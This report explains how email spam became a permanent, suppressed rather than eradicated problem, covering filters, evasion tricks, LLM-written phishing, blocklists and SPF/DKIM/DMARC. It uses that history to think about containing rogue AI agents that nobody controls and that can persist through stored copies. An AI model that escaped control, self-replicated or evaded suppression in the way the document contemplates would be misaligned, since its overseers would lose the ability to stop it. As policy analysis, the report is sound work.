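# Email spam as a precedent for living with a suppressed rogue AI population

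## How did spam become a permanent problem, and why compare it with rogue AI?

Email spam is unsolicited email sent in bulk to advertise, defraud or spread malware. It first appeared in 1978 on ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, became a business in the 1990s, and made up close to nine tenths of all email around 2010. Nobody has stopped it, but mail providers, security companies, courts and banks have reduced the harm to a level that most people tolerate. Spam is therefore a useful comparison when considering how to deal with AI systems that run outside anyone's control, if they can't all be removed.

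### Why email invites bulk sending

Every organisation that receives email runs or rents a mail server. To deliver a message, the sender's server looks up the recipient's server, connects to it and sends the message, following a common set of rules called the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). The two servers need no previous contact, and the message passes through no central office. In its original form, the protocol also doesn't verify the "from" address. Hambridge and Lunde (1999), in *DON'T SPEW*, a memo of guidelines on mass mailings, attribute this to the internet's origins in universities and research laboratories, where people followed the rules largely out of good manners. Mail had no strong authentication, and the network had no way to charge senders for the costs their messages caused at the receiving end.

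Those costs fall mostly on the recipient. Hambridge and Lunde estimated that a paper advertisement in the United States cost its sender about a dollar per addressee, and a bulk email about a hundredth of a cent. A mailing to a million people would therefore cost $1 million by post and $100 by email. A seller who makes $50 on each order breaks even on the email if two people buy, and has no reason to care about the other 999,998. Unlike paper mailers, bulk emailers rarely pay for good address lists or remove dead entries. Recipients pay for their connection and storage, and spend time deleting the messages. According to the memo, some mail service collapsed under spam every day in 1999, and a large provider typically responded by spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on new equipment and passing the bill to its customers.

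*On the Junk Mail Problem* (Postel, 1975) described the weakness before any advertiser used it. A computer attached to ARPANET could not refuse messages selectively, so it had to read everything that arrived to get the messages it wanted. Postel was thinking more of malfunctioning machines than of advertisers. He proposed that each computer count the unwanted messages from each source and, above some threshold, ask the network to discard that source's traffic.

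### From one advertisement to botnets

The first known bulk advertisement went out on ARPANET in early May 1978. According to Templeton's *Reaction to the DEC Spam of 1978*, Gary Thuerk, a marketer at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), wanted to fill two product presentations in California. He had someone type in all the West Coast addresses from ARPANET's printed user directory. The mail program accepted 320 addresses and put the rest in the body of the message, so DEC sent it again to the people it had missed.

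The Defense Communications Agency, which ran the network, quickly called Thuerk's boss and circulated a notice calling the message "a flagrant violation" of the rule that reserved ARPANET for official government business. Jake Feinler, who passed the notice on, added a warning that if users didn't back the rule themselves, they would end up with controls that were a nuisance to everyone. Templeton thinks the hostile reaction kept spam away for many years. That is plausible, because a single operator ran the network, had a list of its users, and could call a sender's employer.

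By the mid-1990s those conditions had gone. In January 1994 someone posted a message headed "Global Alert for All: Jesus is Coming Soon" to every group on Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. The Internet Society (2017) lists it as Usenet's first large-scale spam. On 12 April 1994 two Phoenix lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, advertised their immigration services in at least 5,500 groups under the heading "Green Card Lottery - Final One?" (History of Information, *Commercial Spaming Starts with the "Green Card Spam"*). They did not apologise, and they wrote a book recommending the method. *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts their argument in the book that users' codes of behaviour had no legal force. In 1995 the US government handed the publicly funded backbone of the internet to private companies and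 lifted its ban on commercial activity, so the kind of rule that DEC had broken no longer existed.

Early defences against spam on Usenet also burdened the network. Volunteers wrote "cancelbots", programs that detected a message posted to very many groups and sent out cancellation messages to delete it. By 1999, Hambridge and Lunde reported, the cancellations generated as much traffic as the spam, and administrators had begun to turn to filters.

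Spammers learned to send email from other people's machines. The Internet Society dates the first hijacking of a mail server to 1997. In the following decade spammers moved on to home computers, which they joined into botnets, networks of hijacked machines that an operator controls remotely. By January 2005 hijacked home PCs were sending more than 60 per cent of junk email, according to one estimate quoted in Salon's *How Microsoft is losing the war on spam* (2005). The largest botnet on record, Rustock, later infected over a million computers and could send 30 billion messages a day.

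Botnets made spam harder to stop in several ways. Blocklists of known bad addresses could not keep up because the set of infected PCs changed constantly. Spammers also used those PCs to flood the blocklist services' websites with traffic. The people best placed to fix the infected PCs had little reason to do so. John Levine, who chaired the Anti-Spam Research Group, told Salon that the security holes hurt the owner of an infected PC far less than they hurt the "zillion recipients" of its spam. He wanted Microsoft to give security updates even to people running pirated copies of Windows, which it had declined to do with a major update the year before. Legislation also made little difference. The main US federal law, the CAN-SPAM Act, dates from 2003, before most of this growth.

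### Bill Gates's forecast

In January 2004 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told a small audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos, "Two years from now, spam will be solved." *Gates: Spam To Be Canned By 2006*, a CBS News report, lists the three methods he described. Senders might have to solve a puzzle that only a human could manage. Their computers might have to perform a calculation that would be trivial for a few messages but prohibitive for millions. Or recipients might set a fee for opening mail from strangers, which they could waive for a long-lost relative and collect from an advertiser. Gates expected the last method to win in the long run.

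All of the methods address the source of the problem, the price of a hundredth of a cent, but they assume that spammers pay their own costs. Suppose the calculation for each email took ten seconds. One computer could then send at most 8,640 messages a day, which would put a spammer with a few machines out of business. A botnet of a million computers could still send more than 8 billion a day, using other people's electricity and hardware. Payment has a similar flaw. The economists Justin Rao and David Reiley, whose 2012 article is the subject of Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam*, observed that if every email carried a payment to its recipient, spammers would hijack accounts and collect the payments by sending emails to the spammers' own addresses. There was also no system for attaching payments to emails.

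Two years later, CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target* reported that schemes for verifying senders and for charging them had both made little progress. Scott Chasin of the email security firm MX Logic explained that charging depended on verification, because nobody can bill a sender whose name may be false. In 2004, Microsoft had disclosed that it had applied for a patent on technology for a common identity standard, and the group working on the standard had broken up without agreement.

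Spam's share of all email rose unevenly. Most of the estimates come from security companies, which used different samples of mail, so the figures below show the direction of the change more reliably than its exact size.

| Period | Spam as a share of email | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| December 2003 | 58% | Brightmail, a filtering company |
| January 2004 | about 60% | Brightmail |
| 2004, average | 77% | MX Logic |
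| 2005, average | 68% | MX Logic |
| around 2010 | 88% | quoted by Rao and Reiley |

The Brightmail numbers come from Datamation's *Gates predicts death of spam*, and the last number comes from Pearson's *The economics of spam*. Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013) put spam's share of email at 80 to 90 per cent over the same years. Microsoft at one point reported 97 per cent, which Cluley compared with Gates's forecast in *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong*. Rao and Reiley estimated the volume of spam at about 100 billion messages a day. Spam's share has since fallen to nearly half, but the total volume of email has grown.

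Whether Gates was wrong depends on what he meant by "solved", and Microsoft's account of that shifted. At the time of the speech, a spokesman was already making the softer claim that spam would fall to "a very manageable level" and become almost an afterthought. By January 2005 the company's aim was to help "contain" it. In January 2006 Ryan Hamlin, who ran Microsoft's anti-spam programmes, told the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer*, in a passage that survives in Slashdot's *Has Microsoft 'Solved' Spam?*, that solving the problem meant containing spam until its effect on inboxes was minor, not eliminating it. He said people with good filters had already reached that point. The analyst Maurene Caplan Grey agreed with him in CRN, at least about advertising, but she still worried about messages that carried malicious code or tried to steal identities. Chasin disagreed, saying that filters treated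 the symptom and that somebody still had to pay for carrying the spam, defending against it and keeping up with each new trick. The blog post *What happened to the promised spam solution* (2006) said its author's inbox had got much worse.

### Eradication, suppression and the endemic level

Hamlin and Chasin were arguing about two different goals, for which disease control has settled names.

Eradication means reducing a threat to zero, so that control measures could in principle stop. Smallpox is the standard example. Countries stopped vaccinating the general public once the virus was no longer circulating anywhere.

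Suppression means keeping a threat at a low level through continued effort. Bed nets and insecticide suppress malaria in many places, but the parasite and the mosquitoes remain, and cases rise again if the nets wear out and the spraying lapses.

The endemic level is the level at which a suppressed threat persists while additions and losses balance. In the United States, for example, arrivals from abroad and old dormant infections produce new tuberculosis patients about as fast as treatment cures existing ones, and the country still records thousands of cases a year.

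In 2004 Gates seemed to promise that spam would be eradicated, but in 2006 Microsoft claimed to have suppressed it. The two differ in cost as much as in result. Eradication is a large expense that ends, while suppression may be cheap in any one year but has to be paid for every year, because the problem returns if the work lapses.

### Rogue AI, and the case for the comparison

An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it run programs, send messages or spend money as well as produce text. In this report, a rogue AI is an AI agent that no person or organisation controls. An agent directed by a criminal is dangerous but not rogue, because someone can still tell it to stop. The rogue AI population is the number of rogue AIs active at one time. It excludes stored copies, which do nothing until a computer runs them. However, stored copies can restart a population after every running agent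 has gone.

If such a population existed and nobody could remove it, could governments and companies suppress it enough to keep the harm tolerable, as they do with spam?

Spam is a reasonable place to look for an answer. It comes from many sources that can't be shut off from one central point, often from machines whose owners don't know they are sending it. The defenders are mostly private companies acting for their own reasons, and they have fought spam long enough to leave a record of what worked. The comparison also has obvious weaknesses. A spammer is a person who wants money and may give up when the money stops, while a rogue agent might need money only to pay for its computers, or not at all. A spam message does not copy itself. Most important, the great majority of spam messages do almost no harm individually, so a filter that stops 99 in 100 is a success, but stopping 99 in 100 rogue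 agents might be no success at all if the last one could do serious damage by itself.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, has likened self-replicating agents to botnets, and other writers have likened them to malware. Those comparisons are most useful for understanding how agents might spread and whose computers they might occupy. The comparison with spam adds an example of how people live for decades with a nuisance they have failed to remove.

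The essay in Issues in Science and Technology compares the making of the CAN-SPAM Act with current attempts in Washington to override state laws on AI. It does not discuss AI agents outside anyone's control, but one of its arguments also applies to them. The essay contends that Americans now treat spam as a fact of life partly because Congress chose a weak law in 2003 and cut short the states' stronger experiments, after which people forgot that anything else had been possible. If that is right, the present level of spam is the level people have got used to, and it may be somewhat above the lowest level that was attainable. The essay also concedes that spam is hard to trace and that no law would have stopped it for good. How much lower the level could have gone depends on how each measure against spam worked and how spammers responded.

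## How do filters recognise spam, and how do spammers respond?

A content filter uses a message's contents to send it to the inbox, send it to the junk folder or block it. Mail systems also use blocklists and authentication to check who sent the message. Early filters applied rules written by hand. Statistical filters became popular after 2002, and the large providers now run classifiers trained on their users' reports. Spammers have rewritten their messages to get past each kind of filter.

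### Hand-written rules

A rule looks for one property of spam, such as a subject line in capitals. Rules are easy to write and at first they work well. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) reports that the word "click" alone picked out 79.7 per cent of the spam in his collection, along with 1.2 per cent of his good mail. Legitimate messages wrongly treated as spam are called false positives. Graham spent about six months adding rules, but the last few per cent of spam proved very hard to catch, and the stricter he made the filter, the more good mail it stopped.

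Sahami, Dumais and colleagues had already listed other weaknesses of hand-written rules in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998). Users had to write good rules themselves and keep adjusting them as spam changed. A rule also gives a yes or no without a degree of confidence, so a user who fears losing good mail can't set the filter to act only when a message is almost certainly spam.

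### Word probabilities

Sahami and colleagues used a method called naive Bayes, which does give a degree of confidence. It starts from two piles of mail that a person has already sorted, one of spam and one of good messages. For each word, the program counts what share of the spam contains it and what share of the good mail does. Dividing the share for spam by the share for good mail gives the word's likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule then says how to update the odds that a new message is spam:

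odds after reading = odds before reading × ratio of word 1 × ratio of word 2 × …

Suppose spam and good mail are equally common, so the odds that a new message is spam start at 1 to 1. The message contains "unsecured", which occurs in 10 per cent of spam and 0.5 per cent of good mail, a ratio of 20. It also contains "platinum", which occurs in 5 per cent of spam and 1 per cent of good mail, a ratio of 5. The odds become 1 × 20 × 5, or 100 to 1, a probability of about 99 per cent. If only one message in six were spam, the odds would start at 1 to 5 and end at 20 to 1, or about 95 per cent.

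The method is "naive" because it treats every word as separate evidence. "Money" and "back" often occur together, so a filter that multiplies both ratios counts much of the evidence twice and produces probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Sahami and colleagues conceded that their probabilities were not very accurate, but found them good enough for sorting mail.

Their filter used the 500 most informative features, drawn from words, about 35 phrases and about 20 other properties, such as the hour of sending (most junk arrived at night) and the share of symbols like "$" in the subject line. On 251 test messages it caught 98.3 per cent of the junk with no false positives. Those messages came from saved folders, though, and the users had already deleted much of their ordinary mail. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained the filter on one person's mail from the past year and ran it on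 everything that arrived the following week. It caught 36 of 45 junk messages and marked 3 of 177 legitimate ones as junk. One of these was spam that somebody had forwarded with the comment "Check out this spam...", and the other two were news stories of little interest to the user.

The idea spread only after Graham's essay. In the follow-up, *Better Bayesian Filtering*, he wondered why nobody had taken it up in 1998, and found that the better of two filters presented that year caught only 92 per cent of spam, with 1.16 per cent false positives. His own filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 with no false positives, although he tested it only on his own mail. He counted the words in about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages, including their technical headers, and scored each new message on the fifteen words that most strongly indicated either kind. The counts revealed evidence he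 would never have thought of, such as "ff0000", the code for bright red text, which indicated spam as strongly as any pornographic term.

### Where to set the threshold

A probability doesn't settle what to do with a message. That depends on how much worse it is to lose a good message than to admit a spam. Call this ratio λ, and let p be the probability that the message is spam. Admitting it has an expected cost of p. Blocking it has an expected cost of λ(1 − p). Blocking is therefore cheaper only when

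p > λ / (1 + λ)

The filter should block a message when the odds that it is spam exceed λ to 1. This puts the threshold at a probability of 90 per cent when λ = 9 and 99.9 per cent when λ = 999. The filter would therefore block the message with odds of 100 to 1 at λ = 9 but deliver it at λ = 999. To block it at λ = 999, the filter would need another word with a ratio of at least 10.

Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000), in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, tied λ to what happens to a blocked message. If the filter deletes it, a mistake does serious harm, and λ = 999 is reasonable. If the filter returns it and asks the sender to try a private address, a mistake only gives the sender a little extra work, and λ = 9 is enough. A recipient who doesn't care about the sender's extra work can use λ = 1. They tested all three values on 2,412 messages from a linguistics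 mailing list and 481 spams. The last column below gives the harm from having no filter divided by the harm from using one, so a figure under 1 means the filter does more harm than good.

| λ | Threshold | Spam caught | Blocked messages that were spam | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 82.8% | 99.5% | 5.66 |
| 9 | 90% | 78.4% | 99.5% | 3.94 |
| 999 | 99.9% | 63.1% | 100% | 2.86 |

At λ = 999, the filter beat having no filter at only one setting, with exactly 300 words, where it happened to make no false positives. A version that didn't reduce words to their base forms caught 74 per cent of the spam but blocked about two good messages. Its cost ratio fell to 0.23, because at this λ losing a single good message outweighs the trouble of deleting all 481 spams by hand. The researchers concluded that the filter was not safe enough to delete mail unsupervised.

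The junk folder solves most of this problem, because the recipient can still find a blocked message there. Graham considered losing a legitimate message about ten times as bad as receiving a spam, which fits his threshold of 90 per cent. But he noticed that false positives become more dangerous as filters improve. People stop checking a folder that almost never contains anything they want, so they miss the few legitimate messages that end up there.

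### Why large providers learn faster

A personal filter improves only as its owner receives and sorts mail. Coding Horror's *Some Plan(s) for Spam* describes one that reached 95 per cent accuracy within a day and 97 per cent within a week, but took two months to get close to 99 per cent.

A large provider trains its filter on feedback from all its users. Google (2015) explained that each click on Gmail's "Report spam" or "Not spam" button also trains the filter for later messages. Suppose a spammer sends a million copies of a new message to one provider's users, and one recipient in a hundred reports it. After 10,000 deliveries, the provider has about 100 reports and can still stop the other 990,000 copies. Someone running a personal filter gets one copy and finds out it is spam only by reading it.

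Androutsopoulos and colleagues pointed out that a message is spam because it is mailed blindly to masses of people, and that its wording is only an indirect sign of this. A single recipient has only the wording to judge by, but a provider can also see near-identical messages arriving in thousands of unrelated accounts.

Google added a neural network to Gmail's filter in 2015 to catch spam that could pass for wanted mail. *Email scams surge over the holiday* (2024) describes a large language model that the company trained on spam, phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) and malware. Google said the model blocked 20 per cent more spam than before and reviewed 1,000 times as many user reports a day.

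Graham wanted each user's filter to learn only from that user's mail. A spammer who tuned a message to pass one filter would then know little about whether it would pass another. A shared filter gives spammers a single target, and they can test messages against it by opening accounts with the provider. Google's filter has allowed for individual preferences since 2015, which recovers part of the advantage of separate filters.

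If everyone relies on the same filter, its failure also affects them all at once. On 24 January 2026, Gmail began delivering some messages without checking them for spam. *It's not you* (Franco, 2026) reports that users found junk in their inboxes beside banners warning that Gmail hadn't scanned it. Google said the fault lasted from 5:00 to 9:55 a.m. Pacific time.

### How spammers get past content filters

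Spammers misspelled words early on to evade filters. A rule that looks for an obscene word fails if the spammer replaces the letter "o" with a zero. But once a statistical filter has been trained on a few examples, the altered spelling makes spam easier to detect, because legitimate mail almost never contains it. Graham found the altered spelling to be far stronger evidence of spam than the ordinary word.

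In the mid-2000s spammers began putting their sales pitches inside images, which left word filters with almost no text to check. Filter makers added software that reads text in images and compares the images with known spam. Spammers then distorted the letters and scattered random specks over the background, so that no two copies were the same file.

Spammers can lower a message's calculated probability of being spam by adding innocent text. If the message with odds of 100 to 1 gains three words that are each five times as common in good mail as in spam, the odds fall to 100 ÷ 125, or 0.8 to 1, and the probability of spam drops from 99 to 44 per cent. Graham had seen this happen by accident. One spam got through because it contained "perl", "python" and "morris", which were common in his good mail because he wrote about programming languages and had a friend called Morris. Daniel Lowd and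 Christopher Meek studied deliberate versions, called "good word" attacks, in 2005, and *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) still cites their work.

Operators usually counter added text by retraining the filter. Once enough spam contains the added words, they no longer count in a message's favour. But real messages that use those words lose some protection too, so the filter remains a little less accurate even after the attack has stopped working. Filters that nobody retrains lose accuracy faster, because attackers keep changing what they send. Google states in a security white paper that 63 per cent of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next.

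Graham hoped that good filters would make spammers give up. He estimated that spam drew at most 15 orders per million messages. At a profit of $50 an order, a million messages would bring in $750, and sending them in bulk cost $100 in 1999. A filter that stopped 99 per cent of the messages would cut the income to $7.50, and the sender would lose money. Like Gates's proposals, this fails against spammers with botnets, who don't pay the full cost of sending. Fraudsters could also make far more than $50 from one victim.

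### What providers claim to block

Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware, and puts the number of spam emails at nearly 10 million a minute. These are Google's own measurements, and it doesn't explain there how it made them. If both figures are right, about 10,000 spam emails a minute still get through, or some 14 million a day.

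The claim has also changed its meaning over time. In ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning*, the figure applies to the phishing attempts that Gmail "detects", and a Google manager describes it as the filter's accuracy. Calculating a block rate requires a count of all the spam that arrived, but a provider can count only what its filter caught or its users reported. The 0.1 per cent that gets through is unlikely to be typical, since it consists of the messages best designed to evade the filter, and it may well be more harmful than the rest.

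The block rate also leaves out false positives. Google reported in its 2015 post that less than 0.05 per cent of wanted mail went to the spam folder, and that less than 0.1 per cent of the average inbox was spam. For someone who gets 100 wanted messages a day, 0.05 per cent is one misfiled message every 20 days.

Senders' figures look much worse. Validity, a company that helps businesses get their email delivered, reported that the share of mail reaching Gmail inboxes fell from 90.97 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 81.57 per cent in the third, according to Alaa, in *Gmail Inbox Placement Fell 9.4 Points in 2026, Validity Says*. Validity has a commercial interest in this problem. Its figure doesn't contradict Google's, because many recipients don't want the marketing mail businesses send them, and may think a newsletter was rightly blocked when its sender considers it a false positive.

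That disagreement has become political in the United States. In August 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, Google announced that qualifying candidates, parties and political committees could bypass Gmail's usual spam filtering from 8 September. They must meet verification and security requirements and keep their spam rate below 0.3 per cent (Horne, 2026, *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political fundraising emails*). Google has in effect raised λ for these senders, accepting more unwanted mail so that it blocks fewer campaign messages.

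### Spam written by language models

Language models can reword a message endlessly in fluent prose, which weakens two old signs of spam, clumsy writing and repetition. The most thorough measurement of their use covers hundreds of thousands of malicious and unsolicited messages that the email security company Barracuda detected between February 2022 and April 2025. Barracuda worked with researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago. They assumed that people wrote everything sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and used those messages to check how often their detectors mistook human writing for a machine's. *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (Barracuda, 2025) reports that by April 2025 models had written 51 per cent of the spam, but only 14 per cent of business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee for a payment.

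The Barracuda study found that AI-written messages were more formal and more grammatical than human ones, but no more urgent in tone. Some of the AI messages were reworded versions of one another, which suggested that attackers were testing which wording worked best. Barracuda thinks this style probably helps messages evade filters, but its data can't show that because they include only messages its own systems caught.

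In tests, SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, accepted up to 73.7 per cent of spam that a language model had reworded, but at most 0.4 per cent of spam in which a program had swapped words using a dictionary. Each rewording cost 0.17 cents, which is 17 times the 1999 price of sending a bulk email, but a spammer can send one rewording to thousands of people.

Chidimma Opara, Paolo Modesti and Lewis Golightly tested the big providers' filters with 63 phishing emails written by the model GPT-4o. Teesside University's *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* reports that Outlook let 96 per cent through and Gmail 86 per cent. Yahoo blocked 90 per cent, but it also flagged 58 to 66 per cent of the legitimate AI-written emails the researchers sent, so its filter was evidently stricter but is hard to call better. These results are far from Gmail's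 99.9 per cent, but 63 messages don't resemble a spam campaign, because they don't give a provider a mass of identical copies or a stream of user reports. An experiment would also have to send human-written phishing from the same accounts to show that AI-written text evades filters more often.

The email security company Sublime Security points out that most AI-written mail is harmless, so filters can't simply block it all. If models wrote half of all spam and half of all good mail, AI authorship would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and wouldn't change the odds that a message is spam. Filters can instead use models to judge a message's content. Heiding and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, recognised 97.25 per cent of a set of phishing emails with no false positives.

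In the same study, fully automated phishing emails got 54 per cent of recipients to click a link, the same share as emails written by human experts, while the control emails got 12 per cent. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the gain comes more from personal detail than from good prose. In an experiment with 7,700 participants, a program searched the web for each person's email address and used what it found to write to them. Almost three times as many people clicked as with generic phishing, and it made no difference whether a person or a model had written the generic version. Personalised messages also share less text with one another, so a provider has less repetition to detect and learns less from each report.

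## How does sender reputation decide whose mail is accepted?

Sender reputation is a score that email providers build from the past behaviour of the sending server's IP address, which is its numeric address on the internet, and of the domain that the message names as its sender. Rewording a message doesn't change either of them. Providers use the score to decide whether to accept the sender's mail, slow it down or refuse it, often before a content filter scans the text.

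### Why checking the sender is cheaper

To filter mail by content, a provider has to receive, store and process the whole message. The sender's IP address is visible as soon as the sending server connects, so the provider can check it with one short query and refuse the message before it arrives. Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions* rates the resource use of such a query as low, that of a statistical filter as medium and that of a virus scanner as medium to high. The provider also stores the answer for a while, so checking a spammer who connects a thousand times takes little more work than checking one who connects once.

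Early refusal also keeps returned spam away from innocent strangers. Most spam carries a forged sender address, and a provider that accepts a message and returns it later sends it to that address. If the provider refuses the message during the connection, the sending server has to notify its own user, so a legitimate sender still finds out what went wrong.

### From the connection to the inbox

Suppose a bookshop emails its newsletter to a Gmail user. The shop's mail server finds the recipient's server through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses. The newsletter may not go straight to the mailbox provider. *They Will See Johnny's Message* (2026), a study of encryption in email delivery, notes that a separate filtering service can receive the mail first and forward it. The receiving side then typically makes these checks, although the order varies:

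1. It looks up the shop's IP address on one or more blocklists.
2. It checks that the address points to a server name in the DNS, and that the name points back to the same address.
3. It compares the shop's recent volume with its limits, and may ask an unfamiliar sender to try again later.
4. It checks whether the domain in the "from" address authorised the message.
5. It consults the record of the address and the domain, including how often recipients reported their earlier mail as spam.
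6. It runs the content filter, which chooses between the inbox and the junk folder.

### How a blocklist works

To check the address 192.0.2.99 against a blocklist, the receiving server reverses the four numbers, adds the blocklist's domain name and looks up the result in the DNS as it would a website. If no such name exists, the address isn't on the list. If the reply is a number beginning with 127, the address is listed, and the last digits give the reason.

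Spamhaus, which runs the best-known blocklists, is a non-profit that Steve Linford founded in London in 1998. It is now based in Andorra and says it protects 4.5 billion users. Spamhaus can't block mail itself, so its lists take effect only where mail server operators choose to use them. The lists are free for small non-commercial servers, and large networks pay for a subscription.

Spamhaus's investigators compile its original list, which covers known spammers and the companies that host them. A second list comes from automated tools that recognise infected computers by their traffic. A third, the Policy Blocklist, covers whole ranges of addresses that shouldn't send mail directly to other networks, such as home broadband connections. If mail servers refuse direct mail from all home connections, they don't need to track which home PCs are infected at any given time.

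How a mail server gets off a blocklist depends on why it was listed. According to Spamhaus, someone who runs a legitimate mail server on a fixed address can remove it from the Policy Blocklist in about 15 minutes. The procedure is stricter for known spam sources. Their internet provider, which can disconnect the spammer, has to request the removal and explain how it ended the abuse. Spamhaus doesn't charge for removal, and it alone decides whether to grant it.

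Estimates of what blocklists catch differ widely. Spamhaus claims, in its entry on the Certified Senders Alliance's *SUPPORTER* page, that its lists help users block over 99 per cent of malicious email. *Evaluating IP Blacklists Effectiveness* (2023) found that blocklists miss much of the malicious traffic in order to avoid false positives. That study measured scanning and other suspicious activity against servers, so it doesn't disprove Spamhaus's claim about email, but it does show why a provider needs further checks after the blocklist.

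### Rate limits and greylisting

An address that is on no blocklist may belong to an honest sender, or it may be too new to have been listed. Some servers respond to unfamiliar senders with a temporary error, a practice called greylisting. An ordinary mail server tries again a few minutes later and gets through, but a simple spam program sends each message only once. Spammers can add retries, but the delay gives blocklists time to add their addresses.

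Rate limits restrict how much mail a sender can deliver in a given time. Gmail sets them for each domain and each IP address, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines*, and when a shared IP address reaches its limit, every domain using it has to stop. Google advises new senders to start by sending a small volume to people who want their mail and to increase it slowly, because suddenly doubling the volume can trigger a limit or damage the sender's reputation.

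### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC prove

Email's original protocol lets anyone send mail in any domain's name, which would make a domain's reputation useless. Providers use three standards to prevent such forgery.

With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the connecting server is on the list. However, SPF checks the domain in the return address, which mail servers use for error notices, and not the one in the "from" address that the recipient sees. A spammer can therefore pass the check by using his own domain in the return address and a bank's in the "from" address. SPF also tends to fail when somebody forwards a message, because the forwarding server isn't on the original domain's list.

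With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server adds a digital signature, which the receiver checks against a key published in the signing domain's DNS records. A valid signature proves that someone with the domain's private key signed the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. The signature usually stays valid when the message is forwarded. But the signing domain doesn't have to match the one in the "from" address.

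Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC) closes this gap by requiring the domain in the "from" address to match a domain that passed SPF or DKIM, which is called alignment. The domain's owner also publishes a policy to ask receivers to reject mail that fails, quarantine it or take no special action.

A message that passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC can still be spam, because a spammer can register a domain that looks like the bookshop's and set up all three for it. Authentication gives receivers a name to attach a reputation to, which is also the aim of identity schemes for AI agents. Complaints about the spammer's mail then count against the spammer's domain rather than the bookshop's.

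### The rules for bulk senders

For years, few domains used these standards. The *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) found that, of 247 million domain names examined, more than 60 per cent had no SPF record and 97 per cent had no DMARC record. Many of those domains may never have sent mail, but a provider that insisted on all three standards would have refused a lot of legitimate email. Google and Yahoo therefore set a deadline for large senders, and Microsoft followed a year later. The table summarises Google's guidelines, an account of Yahoo's rules by GMass, which sells bulk-mailing software, and Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*.

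| | Google | Yahoo | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | February 2024 | February 2024 | May 2025 |
| Who counts as a bulk sender | about 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts | "a significant volume", with no figure | over 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com accounts |
| Authentication | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC |
| Limit on spam complaints | 0.3%, preferably under 0.1% | 0.3% | no figure |
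| Unsubscribing from marketing mail | one click, honoured within 2 days | one click, honoured within 2 days | easy to find and use |

The complaint rate is the share of a sender's messages that recipients report as spam. Google's limit is 0.3 per cent, or 15 reports on 5,000 messages. If one recipient in a hundred reports a spammer's message, the spammer's rate is more than three times the limit. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, delivery gets worse gradually once the rate exceeds 0.1 per cent, with no sudden cut-off at 0.3 per cent. A sender above the limit also loses access to Google's help with delivery problems until its rate has stayed below 0.3 per cent for seven days in a row.

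Google introduced the penalties in steps, beginning with temporary errors that warned senders without losing their mail. It started rejecting some non-compliant messages in April 2024 and, according to Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025), increased both temporary and permanent rejections in November 2025. Microsoft moved faster, rejecting non-compliant mail from 5 May 2025, the day its rules took effect, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft cracks down on bulk email with strict new Outlook rules* (2025). However, Microsoft's published guidelines describe the junk folder as the first penalty and rejection as the next. Apple's iCloud Mail has adopted similar requirements, according to Spam Resource's *Microsoft Joins the Club* (2025).

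America's CAN-SPAM Act required marketers to let people unsubscribe, but 97 per cent of spam violated the act in 2004, according to an MX Logic figure quoted in Issues in Science and Technology. The government had to find a spammer and sue to enforce the law, whereas a mailbox provider can enforce its own rules by refusing the mail, even if the sender is abroad or anonymous.

### What the rules achieved

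Google had already introduced a weaker requirement, that mail to Gmail carry some form of authentication. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* credits this requirement with a 75 per cent fall in the unauthenticated messages users received. Valimail, which sells authentication services, repeats Google's figures for the 2024 rules in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*: a further 65 per cent fall in unauthenticated messages, or 265 billion fewer that year, and 50 per cent more bulk senders following good security practice.

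These figures measure senders' compliance, not how much spam disappeared. Some of the fall came from legitimate businesses setting up authentication, and some may have come from spammers doing the same. Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day, so 265 billion is only about 18 days' worth. Scam reports are a more direct measure, and according to Google, Gmail users reported 35 per cent fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. But Google had introduced other protections during that year, including its new language model, so the improvement can't all be due to the sender rules.

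The rules also allow the weakest DMARC policy, under which a domain's owner asks receivers to take no special action against forgeries. Artem Berezin studied ten years of DNS records for the million most popular domains and concluded that their owners had adopted DMARC "as a formality rather than a protection". Receivers can still verify the mail such a domain sends, but its owner has done little to stop others from impersonating it.

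### Legitimate mail refused

Reputation systems also block mail from people who have done nothing wrong. Senders who share an IP address share its reputation, so a small business can have its mail rejected because of another sender's spam. A new server has no record, and its owner has to get every technical setting right before the large providers will reliably accept its mail.

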